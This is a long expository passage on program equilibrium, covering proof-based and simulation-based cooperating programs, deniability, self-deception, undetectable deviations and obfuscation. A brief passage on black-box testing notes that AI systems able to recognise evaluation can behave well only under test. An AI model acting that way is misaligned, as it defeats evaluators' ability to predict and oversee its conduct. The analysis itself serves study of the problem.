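A larger ε, on the other hand, gives more away to defectors. Suppose one player submits a different program, which cooperates with probability *a* when it reads the ε-grounded FairBot. It behaves the same way when simulated, because it has the same input in both cases. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*a*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, each player gains 3 from the other's cooperation and pays 1 for their own, so the player who switched gets on average

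3[ε + (1 − ε)*a*] − *a* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*a*.

If ε is below 2/3, this payoff rises with *a* and reaches its maximum of 2 at full cooperation, so switching doesn't help. If ε is above 2/3, a program that always defects gets 3ε, which is more than 2, so the equilibrium no longer holds. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives the same limit and adds that only one of the two programs needs a positive ε. The other can just copy, because the chain still ends whenever the first one cooperates outright.

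At ε = 0.1, this program gets −0.1 on average against DefectBot, which gets 0.3. DupocBot would avoid this small loss, but this program needs no proofs and works even if nobody understands the opponent's code. *Robust program equilibrium* compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The simulations serve as the earlier rounds, although the game is played only once.

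### Three or more players

The method can fail in a three-player game, where a program would naturally simulate both of its opponents. With ε = 0.1, it would start 1.8 simulations on average, each of which would start another 1.8, and the tenth generation would contain more than 350. Cooper and colleagues show that such a program may never finish. It finishes if it cooperates outright or if both of its simulations finish, so the probability *h* that it finishes satisfies *h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*². For ε = 0.1, the applicable solution is *h* = 1/9, so the program runs forever eight times out of nine.

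Simulating only one opponent is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma that Cooper and colleagues describe, each cooperator gives every player 1, and each defector keeps 2. Each program picks one of the others at random, simulates it and copies its move with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise cooperates. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3. The programs don't need to find out who defected first, because defecting in response lowers every other player's payoff.

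In another of their games, player 1 has to punish the right player. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect and keep 8. Player 1 can punish either of them by taking 3 units from that player and giving them to the other. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection. Player 2 may be the culprit, or may be punishing player 3 for a defection in a deeper simulation. If player 3 is the culprit, punishing player 2 would reward player 3.

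Cooper and colleagues solve this problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates every program, itself included, on shortened versions of the sequence, which give the simulated programs lower counts. No chain of simulations can then be longer than the first count, and the simulations give the program a whole history of play instead of a single move. The program should store and reuse each result, since the number of simulations otherwise grows so fast that the average running time can be infinite.

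With a shared sequence, these programs match the folk theorem for joint lotteries, even with three or more players, except that each player must get strictly more than their minmax payoff. Without one, they fall short even of Tennenholtz's folk theorem, as Cooper and colleagues show with an example of three pirates who have stolen 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate can instead defect and take 14, leaving nothing for those who cooperated. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, the lawyers enforce an even split that leaves all three with 9, whatever the third does.

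Suppose the first pirate's program uses its private random numbers to defect three times in four. The other two programs can simulate it, but because they use separate random numbers, each detects the defection independently, at most three times in four. If both respond to a detected defection by hiring lawyers, often only one does so, and a single lawyer achieves nothing, so the first pirate averages at least 10¾. If they respond by defecting instead, the first pirate averages at least 10²¹⁄₃₂. Both figures are above 10, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium for these programs. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to a much broader class of simulation-based programs, as long as none of them punishes others by running forever. Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can enforce full cooperation here because they detect a changed program every time.

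### Should a program exploit CooperateBot?

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious flaw and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes both. Barasz and colleagues prove that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and that no opponent can exploit it. They also show that without some such test involving a third program, a program of this general kind can cooperate with FairBot only if it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

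PrudentBot's second test needs a stronger proof system than its first. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot runs the second test in a system that adds its consistency as an axiom.

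The next table shows what four programs earn in the Prisoner's Dilemma, assuming the proof searches have no length limit and ε = 0.1.

| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| ε-grounded FairBot | 2 | −0.1 | 2 |

The philosopher Peter Danielson had already taken up this question in *Artificial Morality* (1992), where the players are short programs that can examine each other's code. He contrasts a conditional cooperator, which cooperates with anyone who cooperates with it, with a reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only if the other's cooperation depends on its own. The reciprocal cooperator takes advantage of unconditional cooperators, and Danielson defends it as the more rational of the two.

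One argument for exploiting CooperateBot is that FairBot and CooperateBot are not in equilibrium with each other, because FairBot's author could get 3 by switching to DefectBot. Another is that CooperateBots can make a population vulnerable to DefectBots. Among FairBots, a CooperateBot earns 2 like everyone else, so CooperateBots can become common by chance. Once they make up more than two thirds of the population, a newly arrived DefectBot earns more than 2 on average and can spread. Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBots might drive out the CooperateBots and so make it harder for DefectBots to survive.

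On the other hand, exploiting CooperateBot raises one player's payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 3, which would matter to a player with any concern for the opponent. PrudentBot's test can also go wrong, because it treats lenient programs as gullible. For example, the ε-grounded FairBot responds to what its opponents do, but at ε = 0.1 it cooperates with DefectBot one time in ten. A strict PrudentBot therefore cannot prove that this FairBot defects against DefectBot, so it defects against this FairBot.

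### Do the robust programs cooperate with each other?

Two players may choose different robust programs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* examines four such programs: DupocBot, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded FairBot and CIMCIC. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. This is easy to prove against an exact copy, because the statement becomes "if this program cooperates, then this program cooperates."

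Oesterheld relaxes PrudentBot's second test to deal with lenient opponents, so that an opponent passes if it defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. All four programs then cooperate with each other and with themselves if ε is at most 2/3 and θ at most 1 − ε. At ε = 0.1, a PrudentBot with θ = 0.9 cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot, but one with θ = 0.95 defects. CliqueBot doesn't cooperate with any of the four.

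DupocBot, which searches for proofs, and the ε-grounded FairBot, which simulates its opponent, can cooperate with each other. DupocBot cooperates if there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates. If DupocBot cooperates, the ε-grounded FairBot does too, because it either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot. So if there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

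This is more robust than tolerating extra spaces, since the players don't have to agree on a method. But Oesterheld mostly sets aside limits on proof length, and acknowledges that they matter more for PrudentBot than for DupocBot.

### When the search finds nothing

Over several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DupocBots would do. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted that the searches would run out and both programs would defect.

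CupodBot, which stands for "cooperate unless proof of defection", is DupocBot's mirror image. It cooperates unless it finds a proof, within *k* characters, that its opponent will defect. With a limit of 10 characters it cooperates with DefectBot, because even the simplest proof is longer than that. With a limit of a billion, it finds a proof and defects. When *k* is large, two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks friendlier than DupocBot and never defects against a program that cooperates. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both programs find it.

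Critch and colleagues draw a lesson for human institutions. Two organisations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If they open their books to each other, an expectation of defection can become self-fulfilling, even though neither has changed its policy. Critch and colleagues advise organisations in this position to adopt DupocBot's rule before becoming transparent, so that each cooperates because it can see that the other will. The advice rests on an analogy, since organisations don't search for formal proofs about each other.

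In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, for a specific proof system. They checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Their argument uses the symmetry between the two programs. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and in their proof system the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. DupocBot's search therefore succeeds exactly when CupodBot's does.

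DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. If both searches succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which is impossible because no opponent can exploit DupocBot. So both searches fail. DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets −1. This holds for every limit *k*. The statements the programs try to prove are both true, but neither has a proof short enough to find.

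Duclaux and colleagues also correct a mistake in the earlier work about DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. DIMCID defects against everyone when its limit is large enough, but Critch and colleagues had stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. In formal logic, "if *X* then *Y*" is true whenever *X* is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", and proving this makes DIMCID defect. Löb's theorem then implies that a proof of DIMCID's defection exists.

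Other pairings depend on how hard it is to prove that a search has failed. A program might search for a proof of at most *k* characters that it defects against its own copy, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If such a proof existed, the program would cooperate, so the proof would be false. A sound system has no false proofs, so the search fails and the program defects. No proof that it defects fits within *k* characters. Proving that a search has failed can therefore take a longer proof than the search allows.

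This matters when a program cooperates only because its own search fails. Duclaux and colleagues construct a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot, it finds no proof and cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that the other program's search, which has the same limit, fails. Both get 2 if such a proof exists; otherwise DupocBot defects and gets 3, while the other program gets −1.

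Nobody knows which of these happens. A proof that fits would settle an open problem in logic about how long a proof must be to show that no proof of up to *n* characters leads to a contradiction. The system can prove this for each *n* by checking every case, and logicians have shown that the proof's length must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of *n*. They don't know whether a length of about *n* is enough.

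PrudentBot has the same problem when its searches are limited, because its second test checks whether the opponent's search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. Adding an axiom solved this for unlimited searches, but the limited version can only search longer. The answer to the open problem determines whether two limited PrudentBots cooperate or both defect, and likewise for a PrudentBot and a DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on this kind of question, so both players can have the complete code and still be unable to say what their programs will do.

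## Which forms of deniability and self-deception stop working?

Programs like FairBot cooperate because they can find out what their opponents will do. Deniability, by contrast, lets people act on motives that others cannot establish. Psychologists and economists have studied four ways people gain deniability: concealing what they intend to do, hinting at things they could ask for openly, avoiding learning facts that would oblige them to act, and coming to believe a flattering story about themselves.

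The evidence on all four forms comes from research on people, who have no readable source code, and that research doesn't cover program games. Conclusions about how each form would fare among readable programs are therefore inferences from the rules of the game. The exception is a theorem by Duclaux and colleagues about programs that can change without the opponent noticing.

### Concealed intentions

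An agent that conceals its intention lets others expect one action and then takes another. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models a strong version of this, in which players with more cognitive skill sometimes deceive players with less. A successful deceiver sees the opponent's preferences and chooses what the opponent will believe about the deceiver's next action. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the deceiver can make the opponent expect rock, so that the opponent plays paper and loses to scissors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this power is useless against a purely selfish opponent, who defects whatever they expect. But an opponent who likes to cooperate with cooperators can be led to cooperate, and the deceiver then defects and gets a payoff of 3.

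People also conceal things just to look better. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann 2013) describes an experiment that Ockenfels and Werner ran with 701 members of the public through the website of the German newspaper *Die Welt*. One person, the "dictator", had either €1,000 or €3,000 to share with a recipient, who could not refuse or retaliate. When recipients learned only how much they received, 7.6% of dictators with €3,000 gave exactly €500, which would have looked like a fair split of €1,000. When recipients also learned the total, only 2.6% did so. Most dictators didn't give this amount in either case, but the difference shows that some gave it only when it could make them look fair.

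Reading a program reveals the whole rule that leads to its action, whereas telling the recipients the total revealed only one fact. A program that will defect must contain the steps that make it defect, and an opponent that traces those steps will expect the defection. If the program also announces that it will cooperate, the opponent can check the announcement against the code. Private inputs and random draws may still be hidden from the opponent.

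An author's reason for writing a program can stay hidden, so a greedy author can still deny being greedy. The denial doesn't help against FairBot, which responds only to what the opponent's program does.

### Hints and veiled offers

A driver stopped by the police for running a red light might say, "So maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here." *The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) uses this example to explain why people hint at a bribe instead of offering it openly. The driver hints because the officer might be honest.

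| What the driver does | Dishonest officer | Honest officer |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Ticket | Ticket |
| Offers a bribe openly | Goes free | Arrest |
| Hints at a bribe | Goes free | Ticket |

Suppose the bribe costs $50, the ticket $200 and an arrest $2,000, and half of all officers are honest. Saying nothing costs the driver $200. On average, an open offer costs $1,025 and a hint costs $125. With these outcomes, the hint is the cheapest choice whenever some officers are honest and others take bribes.

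Hinting has this advantage when a dishonest officer will act on a vaguer remark than an honest one. This is plausible because innocent drivers sometimes make the same remarks, so an honest officer who arrests everyone who seems to be hinting will make some false arrests and may be held accountable for them. Pinker and colleagues show that hinting is never the best choice if both kinds of officer respond to a remark with the same probability and that probability is proportional to how direct the remark is. The driver then does best either to say nothing or to make the offer as plainly as possible. With the costs above, the plain offer is better only if fewer than one officer in 13 is honest.

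The same pattern appears where no law is involved. A diner without a reservation who wants to bribe the head waiter may say only that he was hoping for a cancellation. If the waiter is honest, the diner has a long wait but avoids an awkward scene. *Rationales for indirect speech* (Lee and Pinker, 2010) calls this the theory of the strategic speaker, who wants deniability when unsure whether the listener is cooperative or antagonistic.

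If the driver were a readable program, an honest officer could read the instruction behind the remark, which might be "if the officer takes the hint, pay $50". An innocent driver's program could produce the same remark but would not contain that instruction, so the officer could tell the two apart and would no longer face the ambiguity that made an arrest risky.

If the officer is readable too, the driver no longer needs to hint. The driver's program can openly offer the bribe only to dishonest officers. Its average cost is again $125, provided honest officers respond only to what the driver says to them. But an honest officer who reads the program learns that the driver would have bribed a dishonest officer, and could arrest the driver for that alone. The average cost would then rise to $1,025, the same as for offering everyone a bribe. Courts generally require an act, but programs can respond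 to what an opponent would do in another encounter, as PrudentBot does when it checks how its opponent would treat DefectBot.

People also hint when neither side really doubts the meaning. In another of Pinker and colleagues' examples, Harry asks Sally whether she would like to come up and see his etchings, and she declines. She knows what he meant, and he knows that she turned him down. But she may think that he thinks she is naive, and he may think that she thinks he is obtuse, so they can carry on as friends. If he had asked directly for sex, his intention would have been common knowledge, meaning that each would know it, know that the other knew it, and so on without end.

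A program game also removes this protection, at least for code that both sides can understand. Everybody knows that the players exchange their programs, so an author whose program contains a plan knows that the opponent can find it, and the opponent knows that the author knows this. Neither can act as if the other may have missed the plan.

### Choosing not to know

Deniability can also come from not knowing the consequences of one's actions. The best-known experiment on this is in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). A dictator chose between actions A and B, which paid the dictator and a passive recipient the following amounts in dollars, with the dictator's amount listed first.

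| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1 | 6, 5 |
| B | 5, 5 | 5, 1 |

Some dictators knew they were playing the first version, and 74% of them chose B, giving up $1 so that the recipient would get $4 more. Others knew only that the two versions were equally likely, but they could click a button to find out which one they were playing, at no charge. According to Spiekermann, 44% didn't click, and 86% of these chose A. Of those who clicked and learned they were playing the first version, only 25% chose A.

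A dictator who hasn't clicked can expect either A or B to give the recipient $3 on average, so taking the extra dollar seems harmless. The harm comes from not clicking, because a dictator who clicked and always chose what was best for the recipient would get them $5 every time and lose only 50 cents on average.

The click itself might have put people off, since it took a little effort and delayed their payment. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed this difference by making dictators open one of two folders, one that revealed the recipient's payoffs and one that did not. The experimenters never learned who had chosen what. The share of dictators making the fair choice in the first version fell from 78% when they knew the payoffs to 22% when they could avoid knowing. In the original experiment, it had fallen from 74% to 37%. Larson and Capra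 had only 54 participants, half of them recipients, but many later studies have found the same tendency. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, pooled 56 comparisons covering 6,531 participants, 40% of whom avoided information they could easily have had.

Researchers disagree about what people gain from the ignorance. Dana and colleagues conclude that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves, and Vu and colleagues also find signs that people want an excuse that protects their self-image. Spiekermann, drawing on work with Weiss, suggests that some people may sincerely believe that fairness demands a sacrifice only when they are certain of its effect. In *What's moral wiggle room?*, Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) argue that the original account conflated several explanations. They propose that moral wiggle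 room is whatever makes an agent's intentions hard to infer. For example, someone who doesn't click may be selfish, in a hurry or unwilling to pry.

Suppose a program plays the dictator and chooses A. A recipient who sees only the result cannot tell which of these programs made the choice:

- a program that reads the recipient's payoffs and then reports that it didn't know them;
- a program that could request the payoffs but contains no instruction to do so;
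- a program that has no way of getting the payoffs, because the machine never supplies them.

An agent that can read a program's code can tell whether the program is ignorant of the payoffs or feigning ignorance. If the program reads the payoffs and denies it, the denial fails because the agent can see the payoffs enter the calculation.

The program that cannot get the payoffs has a better excuse than any person could have. Someone who never clicked might still have guessed the answer or heard it from another participant. A program's action cannot depend on a number that never reaches it, directly or indirectly, and a reader can confirm this from the code and the list of inputs. Even a program that has a fact can show that the fact made no difference, if the reader can check that the action is the same whatever the fact is. A person who knows something can only promise to disregard it, which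 is one reason to keep referees and the staff of clinical trials uninformed. Pinker and colleagues mention both as cases where leaked information does damage.

The program that could have asked for the payoffs but didn't is just as ignorant, but the recipient can also see that it didn't ask. If fairness demands a sacrifice only under certainty, the program still has its excuse. On Fahrenwaldt and colleagues' account, the excuse is weaker, because asking takes one more line of code and neither hurry nor embarrassment can explain a program's failure to ask. The author may have had an innocent reason for leaving out that line, but the code doesn't show it, so some deniability passes from the program to its author. In a game where the recipient can respond, however, the recipient's program could refuse to deal with any program that doesn't ask.

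### Believing one's own story

In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) develop Trivers's early suggestion about self-deception into a full theory. They argue that self-deception evolved to help people deceive others, and that it also spares them the mental effort of lying.

In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, Pinker (2011) counts a mistaken belief as self-deception only if the mind has two representations of the same fact, one accurate and one systematically inaccurate. The part of the mind that has the accurate one must also control what the other part learns. A thermostat that reads too high doesn't deceive itself, because it has only the inaccurate reading.

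People form convenient beliefs. In an experiment by Konow that Spiekermann describes, pairs of participants each prepared ten letters for mailing. The experimenter credited one partner with 55 to 75 cents per letter and the other with 25 to 45 cents, and told them that the difference was arbitrary. The partner with the higher rate then divided the joint earnings and kept 59% on average. Afterward, these higher-rate partners divided money between two strangers whose rates matched their own pair's. They had nothing to gain, but on average they gave more to the stranger with the higher rate. A control group that had not first divided money for themselves split the money equally between the strangers.

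The result suggests that some people had convinced themselves that a higher rate deserved more money. Spiekermann cannot rule out that they also identified with the stranger who resembled them. The experiment doesn't test whether the convenient belief helped them deceive anyone. In *Protesting too much*, McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec note that the central claim, that self-deception helps people deceive others, has had surprisingly little empirical study. They call it interesting but "almost entirely speculative".

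They also suggest that people deceive themselves to think well of themselves. One part of the mind sends flattering messages and another interprets them, and the two can communicate only through the person's outward behaviour. The interpreting part may discount the messages as self-serving, but people may keep repeating them because failing to say something good about oneself looks like an admission. Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, also thinks that self-deception may have evolved because it directly benefits the individual, without any need to fool others.

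Pinker rejects the idea that people need false beliefs to motivate themselves. Suppose a venture has a 35% chance of success and is worth trying, but a person acts only when the chance seems above 50%. Making the person believe the chance is 70% would work, but lowering the threshold to 30% is better because it keeps the belief accurate for other decisions that may rely on it. For example, someone who always dresses too warmly could adjust the thermometer to read five degrees higher, but would then leave the potted plants outside on a freezing night.

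If self-deception helps an agent only by fooling an audience, it stops helping once the audience can read both the true and the false representation, and the agent is left with the disadvantages of the false one. If it helps by sustaining effort or self-esteem, being read doesn't by itself remove the benefit. But a program's author can always use Pinker's alternative and adjust the decision rule directly.

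### A program with two parts

A program can deceive itself in Pinker's sense if one of its parts chooses the action and another answers questions:

```
choosing part:
    set the plan to "defect"
    send the speaking part the message "I will cooperate"
    carry out the plan

speaking part:
    believe the message
    if the opponent asks, report it
```

The speaking part has no access to the plan. It reports exactly what it believes, so even a perfect lie detector would not flag its answer.

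Trivers's mechanism works perfectly against an opponent that interviews the speaking part and cooperates if the answer is believable. The divided program defects and earns 3, while the interviewer gets −1. But an opponent that reads both parts, and cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it, finds the instruction to defect and defects too, so the divided program earns 0. An honest conditional cooperator earns 2 with its own kind. If it also earns 2 with interviewers, the divided program does better only when fewer than a third of opponents read the choosing part.

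The reader needs to find out which part of the program determines the action, not whether the part that speaks is honest. Here the stored belief has no effect on the choice, so it gives the program no deniability.

If the author changes the choosing part so that it does whatever the speaking part believes, the program now cooperates, and the belief "I will cooperate" is true. If the belief is instead "I cooperate with those who cooperate with me", the program is a conditional cooperator. A self-image that controls the program's choices in this way is a commitment, and the other side can rely on it as it would on any other instruction. If the self-image controls those choices only when little is at stake, the other side will see that limit too.

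A false belief about something else can also act as a commitment. A program playing Chicken might calculate its best action while wrongly believing that a crash is worth 5 to it instead of 0. Going straight then seems better whatever the other driver does. An opponent that reads the program will see that it will go straight, and will swerve, so the mistaken program gets 3. The advantage comes from the belief's visible effect on the action, so it remains even if the opponent knows the belief is false.

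Pinker's argument applies here too. A program with accurate beliefs and the instruction "go straight" gets the same payoff of 3. The false figure adds only a risk of mistakes in other decisions. If the program also chose its opponents, for example, it would look for drivers who never swerve, because it would expect to get 5 from each crash.

### Changes that the opponent cannot detect

The interviewer's problem is more general than self-deception. Duclaux and colleagues study games in which each program receives some information about its opponent, but not necessarily the opponent's code. Let *s*(*p*) be what the opponent observes about program *p*. Under full transparency, *s*(*p*) is the exact code of *p*, and in an interview it is the set of answers *p* gives.

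A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program *p* they might submit, every observation *m* their program might receive about the opponent, and every action *x* in the base game, there is a program *p*′ for which two things are true:

- *s*(*p*′) = *s*(*p*), so the opponent cannot distinguish *p*′ from *p*;
- *p*′ plays *x* when it receives *m*.

Players who can only interview each other's programs are in this position if the authors can freely change the choosing parts. An author can replace the choosing part with one instruction, "play *x*", and leave the speaking part unchanged.

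Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure equilibria of the base game. "Pure" means that the players don't randomise. The proof is short:

1. Suppose *p* and *q* form a program equilibrium in which *p* plays *a* and *q* plays *b*.
2. Let *x* be the first player's best reply to *b* in the base game. By the definition, some *p*′ looks the same as *p* to the opponent and plays *x* on receiving the same information about *q*.
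3. If the first player submits *p*′ instead, *q* receives the same observation as before and still plays *b*. The first player now gets *u*₁(*x*, *b*).
4. In an equilibrium this switch cannot pay, so *u*₁(*a*, *b*) is at least *u*₁(*x*, *b*). The action *a* was therefore already a best reply to *b*.
5. The same argument applies to the second player, so *a* and *b* form an equilibrium of the base game.

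The other direction carries over from full transparency, because programs that always play their part in a base-game equilibrium ignore whatever they observe.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperating programs get 2 each, but either author could switch to defection undetected and get 3, so only mutual defection remains an equilibrium. In Chicken, a readable threat can support the outcome in which both drivers swerve. That equilibrium also disappears, leaving the two in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. Deniability on both sides therefore removes the pure equilibria that conditional commitments had added to these games.

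The divided program also gets its payoff of 3 only because its opponent makes a mistake. An interviewer gets −1 against the divided program and would get 0 by defecting. Once interviewers learn that the answers don't predict the action, they have no reason to cooperate with anyone, including honest programs that give the same answers. Duclaux and colleagues don't discuss self-deception, but their definition covers it because the definition concerns only what the opponent observes, not whether the speaking part believes its answers.

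Their own example is black-box testing, in which one player sees how the other's program behaves on a set of test inputs but not how it works. The program can behave well on every test input and do anything on the others, so testing can deter opportunism only if the program cannot tell the real interaction from a test. Duclaux and colleagues point out that evaluators of AI systems face this problem when a system can recognise when it is being evaluated.

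Undetectable deviations are impossible under full transparency in any game where players have more than one action to choose from. By definition, deviations are undetectable only if every group of programs that look the same to the opponent includes at least one program for each action. With eight possible programs and two actions, each group needs at least two programs, so the opponent can distinguish at most four groups. An opponent who sees the exact code can tell every program apart and will notice any replacement.

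The proof treats the players separately, so half of the result holds even if only one of them can deviate undetectably. In any pure equilibrium, that player's action must be a best reply to the other's, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means defecting. The other player, however readable, then does best to defect too, and both get 0. The player with deniability could do better by giving it up, since two readable players can reach an equilibrium in which each gets 2.

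## What can a readable agent still keep hidden?

An opponent with a program's exact code can tell it apart from every other program, but may still be unable to work out what it will do. Suppose a player submits this program:

```
run program A
cooperate
```

An agent could be written to run some program A and cooperate once A finishes. If A never finishes, the agent never chooses an action. A might, for example, search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and stop if it finds one. Predicting whether the agent cooperates would then require settling the conjecture. A reader that could always tell whether an opponent cooperates could therefore tell, for every program A, whether A finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that, so no such reader exists.

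Henry Gordon Rice extended this in his 1951 doctoral dissertation to every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide for every program whether that program has such a property. The theorem concerns what programs do, not how they are written, so it doesn't affect CliqueBot, which only compares texts.

Rice's theorem rules out a method for determining the behaviour of all programs, but the behaviour of some programs can still be determined. *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, a forum post, therefore goes too far in suggesting that one agent couldn't blackmail another after reading its source code because it could never establish how the other makes decisions. Several replies make this point, noting that a program consisting only of "return 0" plainly finishes. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*,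 from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, draws an analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

The theorem also assumes that programs may run forever. If the rules require an answer within a million steps, a reader can find out what a program does with a given input by running it for that long. The difficulty is then the amount of computation required, and it becomes severe if the reader wants to know how the program would treat every possible opponent.

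A reader can also refuse to cooperate with any program it cannot verify, as DupocBot does, which gives authors a reason to write programs that are easy to check. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* proposes a method for computers that receive programs from strangers. The stranger must supply a proof that the program obeys a stated safety policy, and the computer only has to check the proof, which is quick and easy. Another method is to accept only programs in a restricted language such as Coq, where every valid program finishes. Both methods reject some harmless programs because their authors could not find a proof or write them in the restricted language.

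### Obfuscated programs

Some authors instead want a program that others can run but not understand. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first published in 2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues describe an ideal obfuscator. It rewrites a program without changing what it does, so that anything a reader can efficiently compute from the new text, the reader could also compute by running the program on chosen inputs. They call the rewritten program a virtual black box and prove that no obfuscator can turn every program into one.

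The proof starts with two secret strings, α and β, each *k* bits long, and two programs:

- Program C outputs β if its input is α, and zeros otherwise.
- Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Someone who has both texts, however scrambled, can give C's text to D, and D outputs 1. Someone who can only query the programs would have to guess a secret string, with a one in 2ᵏ chance per guess, so they cannot tell C from a program that always outputs zeros. Barak and colleagues then combine C and D into a single program with the same weakness. The text reveals more than queries do because a reader can use it as input to another program. Programs in a program game also use each other's texts as input.

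Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived, and their result doesn't show that every program is impossible to hide. They also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same length and give the same output on every input, and someone obfuscates one of them, no efficient reader should be able to tell which one it was. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) explains that an obfuscator with unlimited time can easily achieve this by replacing each program with the alphabetically first program of the same length that does the same thing.

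Researchers took almost 20 years to find an efficient method of obfuscation. They based many constructions on new assumptions, and others broke several of those assumptions. The computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser told Quanta Magazine (2020) that fewer and fewer people still believed in the idea. Then Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, built an obfuscator from four assumptions about which problems are hard for computers. Cryptographers had long used all four for other purposes, and two of them concern linear equations with random errors added. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists other candidate obfuscators designed to withstand quantum computers.

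In a program game, such an obfuscator can hide why a program chooses its actions, but not which actions it chooses. Suppose one program calculates what is best for both players, another calculates only what is best for its owner, and both choose the same action against every opponent. If the two are padded to the same length and obfuscated, no efficient reader can tell which is which. The definition no longer guarantees this if they would treat even one opponent differently. Obfuscation can also lead readers such as DupocBot to defect, because they cooperate only if they find a short proof that the program will cooperate with them.

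An agent that can only run an obfuscated program on sample inputs can't be certain what the program does on any other input, however many it tests. Suppose the program cooperates on every 40-bit input except one. There are about a trillion such inputs, so a million random tests have less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding the exception. In a program game, though, an agent only needs to know what its opponent does on reading the agent's own source code, and it can find this out with a single run if the opponent uses no random draws or private inputs.

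### Private information and costly conflict

An opponent that has read a program's code still doesn't know its private inputs, the data that only that program receives. In many disputes, these inputs matter most.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example about war. Two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1 proposes a split, and if Country 2 rejects it, they fight. Suppose the winner takes the whole territory and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Country 2 wins with probability 0.6 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and only Country 2 knows which it is. War is worth 0.5 to a strong Country 2 and 0.2 to a weak one.

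Suppose Country 1 thinks there is a one in four chance that Country 2 is strong. If Country 1 offers 0.5, Country 2 accepts whether it is weak or strong, and Country 1 keeps 0.5. If Country 1 offers 0.2, a weak Country 2 accepts and Country 1 keeps 0.8, while a strong one fights and Country 1 gets 0.3. The low offer is worth 0.675 on average, so Country 1 makes it and ends up at war whenever Country 2 is strong. Both countries would have preferred a peaceful split of 0.4 to Country 1 and 0.6 to Country 2 over that war. With these costs and odds of winning, the low offer is better for Country 1 whenever the chance of a strong opponent is below 60%.

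Commitment alone doesn't prevent the war. Suppose the countries submit programs meant to keep the peace in every case. A strong Country 2 would rather fight than accept less than 0.5. A weak Country 2 can submit the same program as a strong one, so it must get just as much. That leaves Country 1 with at most 0.5, but it could average 0.525 by always fighting, so it won't agree.

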